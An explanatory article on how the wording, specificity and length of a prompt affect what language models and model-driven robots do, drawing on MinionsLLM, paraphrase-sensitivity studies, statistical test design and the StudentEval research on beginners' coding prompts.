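# How the phrasing style of a prompt changes what a language model does with the same task

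## The same task asked for in three ways

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to get it to do something. People who want the same thing rarely write the same prompt. One person uses everyday words, another uses the vocabulary of a trade, and a third spells out every step. Phrasing style is how a person words a request, as distinct from what they ask for. It can change what a model writes and, where the model controls a robot, what the robot does.

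Garcia Rincon and Ferrante (2025), in *MinionsLLM*, sorted prompts into three such styles. Their system turns a typed request into a control program for simulated robots, which roam an area scattered with good parts and scrap. All three example prompts begin with "Your task is to find a good part". The *layman* prompt, meant to show how an average user would put it, ends there. The *technical* prompt continues with "and if you do pick it up", which the researchers describe as logical language. The *verbose* prompt, which they call "spoonfed", is meant to be a longer version of the technical style, and it adds a separate sentence: "If you detect a good part, pick it up."

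The prompts differ less in style than their labels suggest. The verbose one has seventeen words and the technical one fifteen, and neither contains a technical term. Even the layman prompt is a little stiff, since few people begin a request with "Your task is to". The main difference is in content, because the layman prompt contains no instruction to pick anything up.

In the MinionsLLM experiment, the task called "Find" means finding a good part and picking it up, and the score counts good parts picked up. A robot that followed the layman prompt to the letter could move to a good part, stop beside it and score zero. Suppose the layman prompt did worse in such a test. Nobody could tell whether everyday language had confused the model or whether the model had never received half of the task. (Garcia Rincon and Ferrante ran all three styles but published no separate score for each, so the comparison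 stays hypothetical.)

### Register, specificity and length

Three properties of a prompt are tangled together here. Register is the kind of language that suits a setting or group, such as everyday, formal or technical language. Specificity is how much of what the task requires the prompt states outright. Length is simply the number of words. On paper, at least, a writer can change one and mostly leave the others alone. Take "Find a good part and pick it up" as the starting point:

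| Reworded request | Main change | Still the same task? |
|---|---|---|
| "Go grab a good part." | More casual register | Yes |
| "Locate one serviceable component and retrieve it." | More technical register | Nearly: "retrieve" can also mean bringing it back |
| "What I'd like you to do is look around for a good part and then, when you've found one, pick it up." | Greater length | Yes |
| "Find a good part." | Lower specificity | No: the picking up has gone |
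| "Find a good part, pick it up and hold it until I tell you to let go." | Higher specificity | No: there is a new requirement |

The "retrieve" example shows how hard it is to separate the properties in practice. Near-synonyms have different implications, so a change of register can unintentionally change the task. The properties also tend to change together, because a more exact request usually needs more words.

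A paraphrase rewords a prompt without changing the requested task. An underspecified prompt omits something needed to determine what counts as success. By these definitions, the technical and verbose MinionsLLM prompts are close paraphrases of each other, while the layman prompt is an underspecified version of both. The verbose prompt is worded more like the checks the simulated robots can perform than the technical prompt is, because it contains the word "detect" and one of those checks is whether the robots detect a good part.

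Whether a prompt is underspecified depends on what the person wanted. If an operator only needed to know where the good parts were, "find a good part" would be a complete request, and the two longer prompts would include more than the operator needed. Every prompt leaves something out. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a benchmark that pairs a one-line goal for each task with a test of success. One goal is to water every potted plant with the kettle. To pass, the robot must give every pot at least 60 millilitres and spill no more than 20% of the water. People don't mention millilitres when they ask a housemate to water the plants, and a sensible housemate can do the job without that detail. Other goals leave much less open. In the chess task, the robot must play Black's mate in one, and the position on the board almost fully determines the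 answer.

Some requests, though, leave out information that common sense can't supply. In Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, a user asks a robot to sort objects into the correct compost, recycling and trash bins. The correct bins depend on local rules, which the request doesn't include, so Google lets the model search the web for them before it plans the sorting. The model would still need to look up the rules if the request were politer, longer or more technical.

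### What the model reads

The user's sentence is often only a small part of what reaches the model. MinionsLLM wraps each request in an instruction to generate only a control program, and it can also put general instructions and worked examples in front. One of the sample requests in its two-example template is "Find any part in the environment and pick it up". This gives the model a strong hint that finding goes with picking up, even if the user never mentions picking anything up. A request that looks underspecified on its own may therefore be less so in context, so anyone comparing phrasings needs to know what else was in the prompt.

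Before the model processes this text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model uses that sequence to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "find a good part and pick it", the token "up" should get a high probability and "purple" almost none. The software chooses a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

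Whether a language model is asked for an explanation, a plan or a computer program, it receives the task and the phrasing style together in one string of tokens. Any separation between them has to come from training.

Training sets the model's weights, the many adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. In the main phase, a training program runs the model over a huge body of text and changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. For example, Garcia Rincon and Ferrante fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 model on 300 examples that paired requests with control programs. They froze the original weights and trained a small number of added ones, going through the examples three times.

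Fine-tuning adapts a model to texts like its examples, so the phrasing of those examples matters. Garcia Rincon and Ferrante included all three styles. A script produced the technical and verbose prompts by reading through each control program in order. An OpenAI model wrote all but five of the layman prompts, and the researchers added those five themselves. The layman prompts may therefore not match how ordinary people talk.

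### From words to movement

There are two main routes from a request to a robot's physical action. On the planning route, a language model writes a plan or program and other software carries it out. MinionsLLM takes this route, using behaviour trees, which are branching plans of conditions and actions that a robot can execute. A tree for the "Find" task might have the robot pick up a good part if it detects one and otherwise keep wandering. Picking up is a separate action in the tree, so a request that doesn't mention it can produce a plan without it.

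The idea is older than ChatGPT. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes an early case, SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. They had noticed that a language model could break a job into small steps. To clean up a spill, for example, a robot must first get a rag and go to the spill. Google's newer planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, similarly turns "clean up the table" into a plan and calls a suitable tool for each part, such as the robot's control interface or a separate model for grasping.

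The direct route uses a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains that a VLA takes in text, camera images and information about the robot and produces a series of actions, whereas a language model takes in text and produces text. The term dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a model it had trained to generate robot actions directly. In one test, described in Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, researchers set out a can of Coca-Cola and photographs of three celebrities, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although its robot training data had never included her. Grounding means working out which real object, place or action a phrase refers to, and here the model had to ground a name in a photograph using knowledge from the web.

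The routes differ in when a misreading of the prompt becomes visible. A person can read a plan before the robot moves and notice that it leaves out the pick-up step. A VLA often produces nothing to read before the robot moves, so the first sign of a misreading is the arm reaching for the wrong thing.

Both routes are in current use. In Artificial Analysis's November 2026 benchmark, nine language models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

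Most of the failures were in handling objects. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, but none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. In a side experiment, the testers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. A robot's success rate therefore depends on both how the model interpreted the request and what it could physically do, and a study of phrasing has to separate the two.

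*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of the same name, Google DeepMind's current VLA, as the company's most capable. The launch included a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*, a Chinese news report on the launch, a humanoid robot picked single car parts from bulk bins and placed them in trays in the order the cars on the line required, with a 96% success rate. This figure is not comparable with Astra's 61 out of 100, which covers ten different tasks in changing rooms. Neither test was designed to compare wordings.

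The Mercedes-Benz robot also combined the routes, with a planning model keeping track of the work while the VLA moved the arms and hands. Epoch AI expects general language models to do more of this planning, deciding what needs doing and where objects belong. Language models can also take over some of the movement control. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same OpenAI series, can specify exact gripper positions itself, though Understanding Robots found that it paused for seconds between movements. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose.

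### Which differences are wanted

Some effects of phrasing are desirable. Someone who asks in plain words why the sky is blue probably wants a plain answer, while someone who asks how scattering depends on wavelength can probably use the formula. Both answers should rest on the same correct physics. If the model tells the first person that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, the plain phrasing has made the answer wrong.

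Unlike a change in phrasing, added information should change the result, so a model that did the same thing for every prompt would be stable but useless. For example, if a user adds "and pick it up" and the robot still only stops beside the part, the model has failed to use information it needed.

A prompt's phrasing should affect a robot's actions less than it affects an explanation. An explanation can be adapted to the listener, but "go grab a good part" and "find a good part and pick it up" should both end with a good part in the gripper. Wording is still weak evidence about the person, so a designer might reasonably want a robot to move more slowly for someone who sounds new to using it. But picking up scrap because the request was casual is an error.

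An underspecified request is harder to judge. On its own, "Find a good part" could mean that the robot should stop beside the part or that it should lift it, and you can't tell which one the user meant by checking whether the robot responds consistently to paraphrases. The robot needs more information, and the simplest way to get it is often to ask the user.

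## How a change of wording reaches the output and how it is measured

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can give a language model different inputs. "Find a good part and pick it up" and "Go grab a good part" share only the words "a good part". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using information from the ones before it in the sequence. The final vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. The model does not compare the prompt with other ways of making the same request. Two wordings produce the same answer when training has adjusted the weights so that the different inputs lead to nearly the same final vector.

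### How far a rewording can move an answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put a rough limit on the effect. They take one possible next token, y, usually the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and treat its log probability as a function of the prompt's representation at a given layer. Call the representation of the original prompt h₀ and that of the reworded prompt h₁. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces a curved function near a point with a straight line of the same slope, which gives:

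log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

Here π(y | h) is the probability of token y given representation h. The symbol ∇ marks the gradient, a vector that records how fast the log probability changes as each number in the representation changes. The dot product of two vectors can never be larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so to the same approximation:

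|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Rewording a prompt changes the output by at most the steepness of the model's function times the distance between the two prompts. If a model represented all wordings of a request as almost the same point, that distance would be close to zero and rewording could hardly change the output.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in eleven small models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, the largest with 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The language models moved prompts with the same meaning further apart, whereas an image classifier trained for comparison moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between prompts grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not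 by enough to stop the bound from rising. When the researchers forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model's sensitivity fell. This supports their account, although removing the difference partway through would be expected to have some effect anyway.

Typing errors moved the representation further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases moved it least. Liu and Chu think this is because a misspelt word splits into different tokens, while a paraphrase keeps most of the original ones. Their paraphrases replaced only one to three words, so a complete rewrite could well move the representation further.

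The bound is an upper limit on how much the output can change, and two prompts can lie far apart in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. The straight-line approximation is most accurate when the prompts are close together, but the main finding is that they are not. The formula also covers only a single token, whereas a robot's control program contains many, and it doesn't predict which of two wordings will work better.

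A rewording can change an answer's probability without changing which answer the model chooses. Suppose it lowers the log probability of the correct answer by 0.1, which cuts the probability by about a tenth. If that probability was 95%, it falls to 86% and the model still chooses the correct answer. If the model was split evenly between two options, the correct one falls to 45% and the model chooses the other. So rewording should change answers most often where the model's top options were already close in probability.

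### Which models vary less

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the variation inside 50 open-source models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. They split a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together push the model towards the meaning "beginner", which neither word does alone. They masked words in every possible combination and calculated each contribution from the resulting scores.

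The sensitivity metric takes the gap between each important combination's contributions under two prompt templates, divides it by the average size of the two contributions, and averages the results. Scores range from 0, meaning no change, to 2. The models scored between 1.268 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.752 (Mistral-7B-v0.3), which is surprisingly high given that the templates in the main experiment differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the important combinations reversed their effect or changed greatly in strength.

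Four things went with lower sensitivity:

- Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses.
- A larger number of parameters, within the same model series.
- A dense design, in which every parameter takes part in every computation. The alternative, a mixture of experts, sends each token to a few sub-networks, and a new wording may send it to different ones.
- Worked examples in the prompt. In most models the biggest drop came with the first example.

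The pattern held when Qin and colleagues switched to real paraphrases and open-ended tasks. All four factors mainly stabilized combinations of a few words, while combinations of many words stayed unstable. An instruction with several linked conditions may therefore benefit less than a short one.

The evidence for size is the weakest of the four. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were not consistently more stable. It measured whether a model's final verdict changed, whereas Qin and colleagues measured its internal workings, so both results can be right.

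### Designing a fair test

To test whether wording matters for a task, a researcher has to change only the wording. The researcher starts by writing several paraphrases, because a single pair shows only how those two sentences compare. Preferably, the researcher writes them before seeing any results.

The next step is to check that the paraphrases still ask for the same thing. In *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, Sotic and Kamps (2025) rewrote 15 questions by hand in nine styles and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 5 how well each rewrite kept the original meaning. The aggressive rewrites scored 5.00 and the polite ones 4.89. Those in technical jargon scored lowest, at 4.28, so some of the apparent effect of technical language may come from a change in the question itself.

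The answers to the jargon prompts were also among the least similar to the original answers, averaging 3.11 out of 5. But prompts that encouraged quick, intuitive thinking got the same 3.11, even though GPT-4.1 had rated their meaning as almost unchanged (4.94), so changes in the prompts' meaning can't fully explain the differences in the answers. The study was small, one model both answered and judged, and the questions concerned values, such as whether honesty matters more than politeness. Sotic and Kamps also didn't report how much two answers to an identical prompt differed.

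That omission matters because models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, and every wording needs repeated runs. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers per wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Wording added variation beyond chance in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The exception was a Llama model that got only about 1% of the questions right and so had almost no correct answers to lose. The researchers also ran an automated check on their paraphrases, and human annotators agreed with it on 97–98% of the pairs.

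After that, the researcher scores every answer by the same rule and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a robot succeeds in 36 of 50 attempts with "Find a good part and pick it up" and in 26 of 50 with "Go grab a good part". The success rates are 72% and 52%, and the rate for all 100 attempts together is 62%. The standard test divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect if the wordings were equally good:

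z = (0.72 − 0.52) / √(0.62 × 0.38 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 2.06

A z of 2.06 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. If the wordings were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments. The result is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a more cautious version of the test, with a continuity correction, gives 0.06, which is above it. The size of the effect is even less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points.

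Suppose the researcher had tried twenty such comparisons. Even if wording made no difference in any of them, about one would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the comparisons were independent. Holm's correction deals with this by requiring the smallest of the twenty p-values to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, a threshold the robot result would not meet.

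The calculation also assumes 50 independent attempts. Ten attempts at each of five tasks provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 50, because a quirk of one task can repeat itself ten times. Bellibatlu and colleagues show how much this can matter. They studied 25 language models in the role of judge, where a model rates or compares pieces of text, and gave each judge the same item under two differently worded instructions. Their measure is:

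effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement when the same wording is repeated

For rating how well a summary hangs together, from 1 to 5, the average effect was −0.181, or about 18 lost agreements per 100 items. For deciding whether a statement was true it was −0.057. Two other tasks showed smaller losses. All four averages were beyond 0.02, the smallest effect the researchers considered important. But seven of the 25 judges came from one company and probably shared training data and habits. Once the analysis allowed for that, only the first two tasks clearly passed. (Much of the large effect on the rating task came from the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, it shrank to −0.074.)

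Bellibatlu and colleagues also note that subtracting the baseline can make an erratic judge model look insensitive to wording. If its verdicts on identical prompts often differ, a change of wording can't lower their agreement much further. They therefore declined to interpret any result where a judge's verdicts on identical prompts matched less than 90% of the time.

A sound test can also show no effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines how models choose between protecting a living being and protecting an object, such as a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour, both out in the rain. A model rewrote 285 prompts, and each of the 262 rewrites that passed the checks ran four times. None of the four tested models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it chose to protect the living being. The study's conclusion covers only these rewrites.

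### Measuring more than the average

Early metrics reduced sensitivity to one number per model. PromptSensiScore, from *ProSA* (2024), ranges from 0, for a model that paraphrases don't affect, to 1. Within a model series, Liu and Chu's bound tends to rise with this score. But a single number leaves out something users would notice.

A model that answers half of all questions correctly however they are worded and a model that answers every question correctly in half of its wordings both average 50%. Faghih and colleagues distinguish them by giving each question an accessibility, A, which is the share of its equivalent wordings that the model gets right. Someone who tries k random wordings gets at least one correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ, and gets only correct answers with probability Aᵏ. Access@k and Reliable@k are the averages of these two probabilities over all questions. With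 five wordings, the first model scores 50% on both, while the second scores 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5. The second model would suit a person who can rephrase and try again, but would be a poor choice for controlling a robot, where a wrong first answer may break something.

Real models show the same trade-off. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two measures ranked the models differently in 53%. For a typical model, the outcome depended on the wording for 55% of questions on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and 20–24% on the mathematics and tool-use tests.

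Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, instead divide the variance in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The left-hand part of the sum is large when some questions are harder than others, and the right-hand part, the variation within questions, is large when the answer to the same question goes from right to wrong as the question's form changes. Variation within questions made up about half of the total in most of the open models and over a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025. These shares include the effects of typos, added quotation marks and other changes besides paraphrasing. They also include random variation, because each version ran only once.

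In the worst case, typos and similar noise lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that these may be easier to process than paraphrases written by people.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that formatting alone could move accuracy by as much as 76 points on some tests. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, objected that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. Many tests are scored by matching answers to a fixed form, or by comparing the probabilities of the listed options without checking what the model would write. If a new template leads the model to give the right answer in another form, the scorer marks it wrong.

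The study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under the rigid scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers by meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were stable with either method. The scorer needs to recognise a correct answer however it is written, which an ordinary program can sometimes do.

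The objection explains some of the large reported differences, but a good part of the effect remains. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of answers, and only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 templates. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 52%. A model's average can stay level while individual answers change in both directions and cancel out. A stable average is therefore more reassuring for someone ranking models than for someone who asks a question once, whose answer may still depend on the wording. Using a language model to judge the answers also adds the judge's own sensitivity to wording, which Bellibatlu and colleagues measured.

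Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, avoided the problem by choosing a requirement that a program can check exactly. They asked models to answer simple questions in a set number of words, N, and counted the words. These are the pooled results for nine models:

| Wording of the requirement | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
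| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

The last wording is clumsy, and few people would write it. The third is ordinary English, but it still scored 18 points lower than the first. The program counted headings and introductory phrases as part of the answer, which is strict, but it did so for every wording.

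The full study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released in 2026. Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain wording and fifth with "Use no word count except N". Of all model pairs, 24.1% swapped places. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off. A model that can draft an answer and count the words before replying might do better.

Measurements on even newer models are limited. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how far models' writing departs from familiar patterns, tested a baseline prompt and five rewordings. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 depending on the wording, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. With only ten answers per rewording, some of that spread is probably due to chance.

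*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) has a larger sample, with 2,105 valid runs in its paraphrase and repetition tests. Every paraphrase of an instruction to consider multiple approaches made a programming model reason more, but the increase ranged from 3.0 times the baseline for a concise version to 6.7 times for a verbose one. Control prompts of matching length had almost no effect.

### The 132,000-prompt study

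*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and one of the hardest to interpret. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, which made 132,000 prompts with the originals. Two variants reworded the instruction, two changed its tone, two added irrelevant background, two made it vaguer and two added errors. Qwen-plus answered every prompt, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

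Instructions with higher average scores had steadier scores. The fitted line was:

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line accounted for 70% of the variation in the averages (R² = 0.70). Some such relationship would appear almost automatically, though Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law. Scores can't go above 100, so an instruction with a very high average has little room for spread. A single failure also lowers the average and increases the spread. If eleven answers all score 90 and one drops to 35, the average falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 16.

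The scoring also adds to the spread, because Grok-4-fast scored all eleven answers together and was told to use the whole scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences. Each prompt got only one answer, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from random variation. A variant that inserts "roughly" into a strict requirement changes the task as well as its wording.

Xie and colleagues then found that instructions with high, steady scores more often contained specialist terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". But the instructions set different tasks, and one that mentions an algorithm is probably about programming, where a good answer may be easier to recognise.

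In a second experiment, the researchers added such terms and directions to existing prompts, which comes closer to showing cause and effect. For programming tasks, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell by half, but the average also fell, from 79 to 73. The additions changed the content of the requests as well as their style. In the researchers' example, a request for a Python function that sorts a list becomes a request that names QuickSort, a specific sorting method. The new prompt leaves less for the model to decide, which is partly why the answers vary less.

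## Technical terms, missing information and length

Naming QuickSort in a request adds both a technical term and information, so either could explain a better answer. In the MinionsLLM prompts, length and information also change together. To tell which matters, researchers have to change a prompt's vocabulary without changing its information, or change the information while keeping the vocabulary the same.

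### Correcting beginners' vocabulary

Beginners often get poor code from language models, and both students and teachers have blamed the students' vocabulary. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation against another, that beginners leave out information the model needs. They used StudentEval, a collection of 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken exactly one programming course.

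Each student worked on eight of 48 introductory tasks. The student saw the name and inputs of a Python function, along with three to five examples of what it should return, and described the function in English. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model then wrote the function from this description and the function's first line. The model did not see the examples, which a program used to test the function. If the function failed, the student could edit the description or give up.

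For the vocabulary experiment, Lucchetti and colleagues took each student's first and last prompt for each task, 953 in all. They marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as lists, loops and strings (pieces of text), and tried 65 substitutions, one at a time. The new terms, some standard and some not, all came from students' usage. One substitution changed "Convert the input into integers" to "Convert the input into whole numbers". Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, wrote 200 functions for each prompt before and after the change.

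Correcting the terminology did not reliably help. The larger model improved slightly when the prompt used "argument" for a function's input or "change" for converting data to another type, but about three such gains would be expected by chance in 130 comparisons. "Change" is also the everyday word, so that gain hardly supports teaching students more jargon.

Some wrong terms did harm. Replacing "return" with "print" had a coefficient of −2.9 in the statistical model for the smaller Llama, which means:

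new odds of success = old odds × e^(−2.9) ≈ old odds × 0.055

A prompt that had worked half the time would then work about 5% of the time. But printing a value displays it on the screen, while returning it passes it to the rest of the program, so the new word changes the task. Calling a list a "set" was almost as harmful, and it also changed the meaning, because a Python set has no order and drops duplicates. Both substitutions changed the vocabulary in a way that gave the model false information.

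Other results are harder to explain that way. The smaller model did worse when "word" or "phrase" stood for a string, although the larger one coped. Replacing students' terms for looping, such as "go through", with "execute a for loop with" lowered both models' performance even more than "print" did. The replacement sounds more technical than "go through", but it is also clumsier and may have fitted badly into the students' sentences.

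### Counting the clues

One StudentEval task asks for a function called total_bill, which takes a grocery list and a tax rate. In the first test, the list has six eggs at $0.99 each, one milk at $1.49 and two loaves of bread at $3.50 each, and the tax rate is 7%:

(6 × 0.99 + 1 × 1.49 + 2 × 3.50) × 1.07 = 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401

One student told the model to multiply the second and third items in each entry, add the results and multiply the sum by one plus the tax rate. The arithmetic is right, but a function that does only this returns 15.4401 and fails the test because the expected output is 15.44. The student then added that a result with more than two decimal places should be cut to two, and the new function passed every test.

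The student wrote "shorten" for this. A programmer would have written "round", which isn't quite the same because 15.446 rounds to 15.45 but shortens to 15.44. "Shorten" was good enough for these tests, but leaving the rule out caused failure.

To test this more widely, experienced programming teachers listed the pieces of information, or clues, that each task required. They found eight for total_bill, including the rounding rule. They then tracked the clues through 303 sequences of attempts at 33 tasks. A student's final prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every clue and 40% of the time when any were missing.

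Incomplete prompts sometimes still worked. In some cases the function's name supplied the missing information, since "total_bill" and "sales_tax" already indicate a good deal about the task. Some students had written the expected answers into the prompt. In other cases, a mistake made no difference to the code. For example, a student might describe adding strings when the inputs were lists, but Python uses the same symbol for both.

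Students who were missing a clue often reworded what they already had. One student never mentioned rounding in total_bill. They made a trivial edit, then added detail about the structure of the list, which the prompt had already described well, and got the same wrong result as an earlier attempt. The next edit supplied a different missing clue, and the student gave up with only the rounding rule left to add.

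Students who went round in such a circle eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who didn't. Three quarters of the edits in these circles only reworded the prompt or changed how detailed the existing clues were. Students broke out of the circle in 44 sequences, 33 times by adding a new clue or expanding an old one, and only seven times by making a trivial edit.

The evidence about clues is weaker in one respect than the evidence about vocabulary, because Lucchetti and colleagues changed the vocabulary themselves but only observed which students included every clue. Those students probably also understood the tasks better and wrote more clearly. The teachers also based the lists of clues partly on successful prompts, which made successful prompts more likely to contain every clue.

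A prompt with all the necessary information could still fail because of its wording. One task was to add up the masses of the planets in a table that also held other objects. A student's description had every clue, including the condition "if the key is a planet". But the table was named "planets", and the model wrote code that checked only whether each entry was in the table, which was always true. The student's terms were correct, but the variable name made the condition ambiguous, and a textbook term for "key" wouldn't have fixed that.

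If the layman prompt in MinionsLLM did worse than the others, then, the missing instruction would be a likelier cause than the plain vocabulary.

### A newer test

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and code-davinci-002 was already old by then. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, but they studied comments instead, the notes in ordinary language that programmers put in code. Comments have no effect when a computer runs the program, but they do affect what a language model does, even when the model wrote them itself.

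Three strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7, solved programming problems and began each solution with comments. Pan and colleagues placed these comments at the start of a weaker model's answer and let it continue from there. When the strong model's solution was correct, its comments raised the weaker models' success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

The researchers then had the correct comments from one strong model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rewritten in four ways and gave the results to two weaker models. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the original comments:

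| Rewrite | Qwen3-8B | Seed-Coder-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Shorter | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| More hesitant | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Vaguer | −7.0 | −5.3 |

Vagueness was the only change that reliably hurt either model. Shorter comments produced a statistically significant gain in Seed-Coder-8B, but Qwen3-8B did worse with them.

Another test introduced an error into one step of the comments while keeping their length and tone the same. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the problems without comments, 70.8% with correct comments and 48.2% with comments containing the error. In one problem, the useful comment amounted to an instruction to add a series of numbers that the model would otherwise have multiplied.

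These comments appeared inside answers rather than in users' requests, and they described the solution, which a person asking for a program usually doesn't know. The weaker models were also small. Still, as with the student prompts, rewording the information had little effect, and removing some of it did more harm.

Stronger models should handle beginners' vocabulary at least as well, since the larger Llama already interpreted "word" correctly as meaning a string. They may also guess more missing details, for example that a grocery bill shouldn't include fractions of a cent. But no model can infer from general knowledge that a particular office allows no meetings after three on Fridays.

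### How much detail is enough

A prompt can name only the desired result or spell out how to reach it. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) tested levels of detail between these extremes. GPT-4.1 wrote a detailed, step-by-step description of the correct solution to each of 284 programming problems. Another model condensed these into summaries with word limits ranging from 10 to 200. The hardest problems came from ParEval, a set of scientific computing tasks, and required code that runs on several processor cores at once.

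These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on those problems and on HumanEval, a set of easier Python tasks:

| Description in the prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, parallel code |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the start of the code | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full description | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| The benchmark's own description | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, most of the improvement came at short lengths. The model reached 79.9% with 50 words, and did as well with 100 words as with the full description. On the parallel problems, it kept improving up to the longest version. Almost all the summaries stated the goal, but longer ones more often specified the inputs and outputs, covered unusual cases and broke the job into steps.

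Zi and colleagues suggest that the fall from 92.1% to 86.0% on HumanEval may come from redundancy or overload. The difference is ten problems out of 164, with one attempt at each, so it is weak evidence that too much detail does harm. The 96.7% also needs some caution, because the researchers edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 full descriptions of parallel problems until this same model could solve them. The descriptions also came from finished solutions, so a user able to write one would already have done much of the programming.

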